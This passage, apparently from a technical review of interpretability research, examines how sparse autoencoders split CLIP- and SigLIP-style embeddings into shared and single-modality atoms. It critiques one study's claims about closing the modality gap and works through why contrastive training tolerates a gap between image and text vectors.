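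In the table below, the bridge ratio is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one shared atom, divided by that of pairs with none. Recall is how often the true partner ranks first among 256 candidates when the aligned autoencoder rebuilds the vectors, either from all atoms or from the shared ones only. COCO, a set of photographs with descriptive captions, was not in the autoencoders' training data.

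| Model | Bridge ratio, standard | Bridge ratio, aligned | LAION recall, all atoms | LAION recall, shared only | COCO recall, all atoms | COCO recall, shared only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
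| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The results are more mixed than the abstract's claims that shared atoms carry the entire alignment between modalities and that removing the other atoms closes the modality gap "without harming performance". A ratio of 4.23 means that shared atoms account for about 81% of the bridge score, and for SigLIP2 the share is only 60%. The ratio rises by more than an order of magnitude only for the smaller CLIP model, not across models as stated in the text. For the other five models, it rises by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

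Recall is the better test, since the bridge score rewards much the same thing as the alignment term. Removing the single-modality atoms lowers recall only a little on LAION, except for the smaller CLIP model, but on COCO it lowers recall by 5 percentage points on average. These drops are measured against rebuilt vectors. The smaller CLIP model's original vectors have a COCO recall of 0.71, and rebuilding them lowers recall more than removing the atoms does. On ImageNet, classification from class names alone improved very slightly after the removal.

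Removing the single-modality atoms makes the two distributions more alike. On LAION, it lowers the distance between them from 0.68 to 0.36 for the smaller CLIP model. Subtracting each modality's mean brings the means together and preserves recall better, but it leaves that distance almost unchanged at 0.69, so the gap contains more than a constant offset.

Most of the single-modality energy is close to a constant offset. The strongest single-modality atoms are near-copies of each other, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and are never active together. They behave like slight variations on one fixed vector for images and one for texts. But some of them respond to recognisable features, such as logos in images and news style in texts. Other single-modality atoms respond to bad cropping in images or to lists of names in texts.

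A practical use is editing by vector arithmetic. To search for a blue version of a red dress, one can add the text vector of "is not red but blue" to the image vector. When the whole text vector is added, a classifier can tell the results from real image vectors with 86% to 99% accuracy. Adding only the text's shared atoms lowers this to between 61% and 77%, where chance is 50%. Retrieval on a fashion dataset improves by at most two percentage points.

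### Two dictionaries for the same vectors

Papadimitriou and colleagues found mostly single-modality atoms, while Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly shared ones. The studies used different training data and different autoencoders, but the alignment term is probably the main reason their results differ. This term hardly changes the reconstruction error, so the vectors alone are not enough to determine which description is right.

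Dictionary size and the number of active atoms also matter. With 64 times as many atoms as dimensions and 50 active atoms, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on CLIP has a bridge ratio of 2.71, as good as the aligned version's 2.69. The alignment term also does not make training more reproducible. Adding it raises the average distance between dictionaries from different runs on CLIP from 0.15 to 0.22, whereas a constraint that singled out the true dictionary should lower that distance.

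*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) adds a different kind of structure by grouping neighbouring image patches that attend to each other. Two penalties encourage an atom to be active throughout one group and inactive in the others. The paper uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative model that processes image patches and text tokens in one network, so the contrastive theorems do not apply. At layer 15, the average overlap between an atom's active patches and a coherent image region, as a share of their combined area, rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the explained variance stayed above 99%.

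Although the penalties apply only to image patches, the share of atoms with matching image and text explanations rose by 4.3% at layer 5. Language models wrote and compared those explanations, so the gain shows that the atoms are easier to describe consistently. Testing whether the atoms are also closer to the model's true factors would require data with known factors.

### Why trained encoders keep what the optimum lacks

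The block theorems state that optimal encoders discard modality-specific factors and give both members of a pair the same vector. CLIP-style models do neither, but they could still be well trained, because the theorems assume a fixed encoding size and an objective that penalises any distance between paired vectors. CLIP has spare output dimensions and learns its temperature, so a gap between paired vectors need not increase its loss.

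Let $u$ and $v$ be the length-one vectors that two ideal encoders without a gap give to an image and a text. Now add two outputs, one for each modality:

$$h_x=\left(\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u,\ a,\ 0\right),\qquad h_t=\left(\sqrt{1-a^2}\,v,\ 0,\ a\right).$$

Both vectors still have length one, and their dot product is $(1-a^2)\,u^{\top}v$. Multiplying the temperature by $1-a^2$ as well keeps every probability in the contrastive loss the same, but images and texts now lie in separate regions. If $u$ and $v$ average to zero, the image and text means are $\sqrt2\,a$ apart. CLIP's distance of 0.72 between these means would correspond to $a=0.51$ and a temperature 26% lower.

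Fixing the temperature at $1/\kappa$, as in the earlier proof that optimal encoders for the sphere model must agree, rules out this construction. The alignment-entropy objective also rules it out, because paired vectors in the construction would be at least $\sqrt2\,a$ apart.

Lighting can survive in the same way. We replace the image's extra output $a$ with two outputs, $a\cos\varphi$ and $a\sin\varphi$, and let the angle $\varphi$ depend on the lighting. No text vector uses these outputs, so no dot product changes. A linear probe could read $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ from the image vector, and a sparse autoencoder would find image-only atoms. Similarly, Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that removing a modality-specific component leaves all rankings unchanged if the component has the same dot product with every candidate. The lower recall on COCO suggests that the atoms they removed do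 not meet this condition exactly and also carry some shared content.

The loss permits a gap, but this does not explain why one arises. In the experiments of Daunhawer and colleagues, the encoders mostly discarded the image-specific factors even when they had spare outputs. Earlier studies reviewed by Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrow cones that each modality's vectors occupy, the dynamics of contrastive training, and mismatched pairs. Schrodi and colleagues point to captions that contain less information than their images. These causes can act together, and if the gap raises the loss little or not at all, training puts little pressure on the encoders to remove it.

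Some single-modality atoms may also come from the autoencoder, which can split a shared concept into an image copy and a text copy, as it did in the synthetic test. Rendered scenes could help distinguish the two explanations. If changing only the lighting moves the image vector along an image-only atom, the encoder has kept the lighting. If the atom responds to the object's shape, and a text-only atom with nearly the same direction responds to the word for that shape, the autoencoder has probably split a shared concept.
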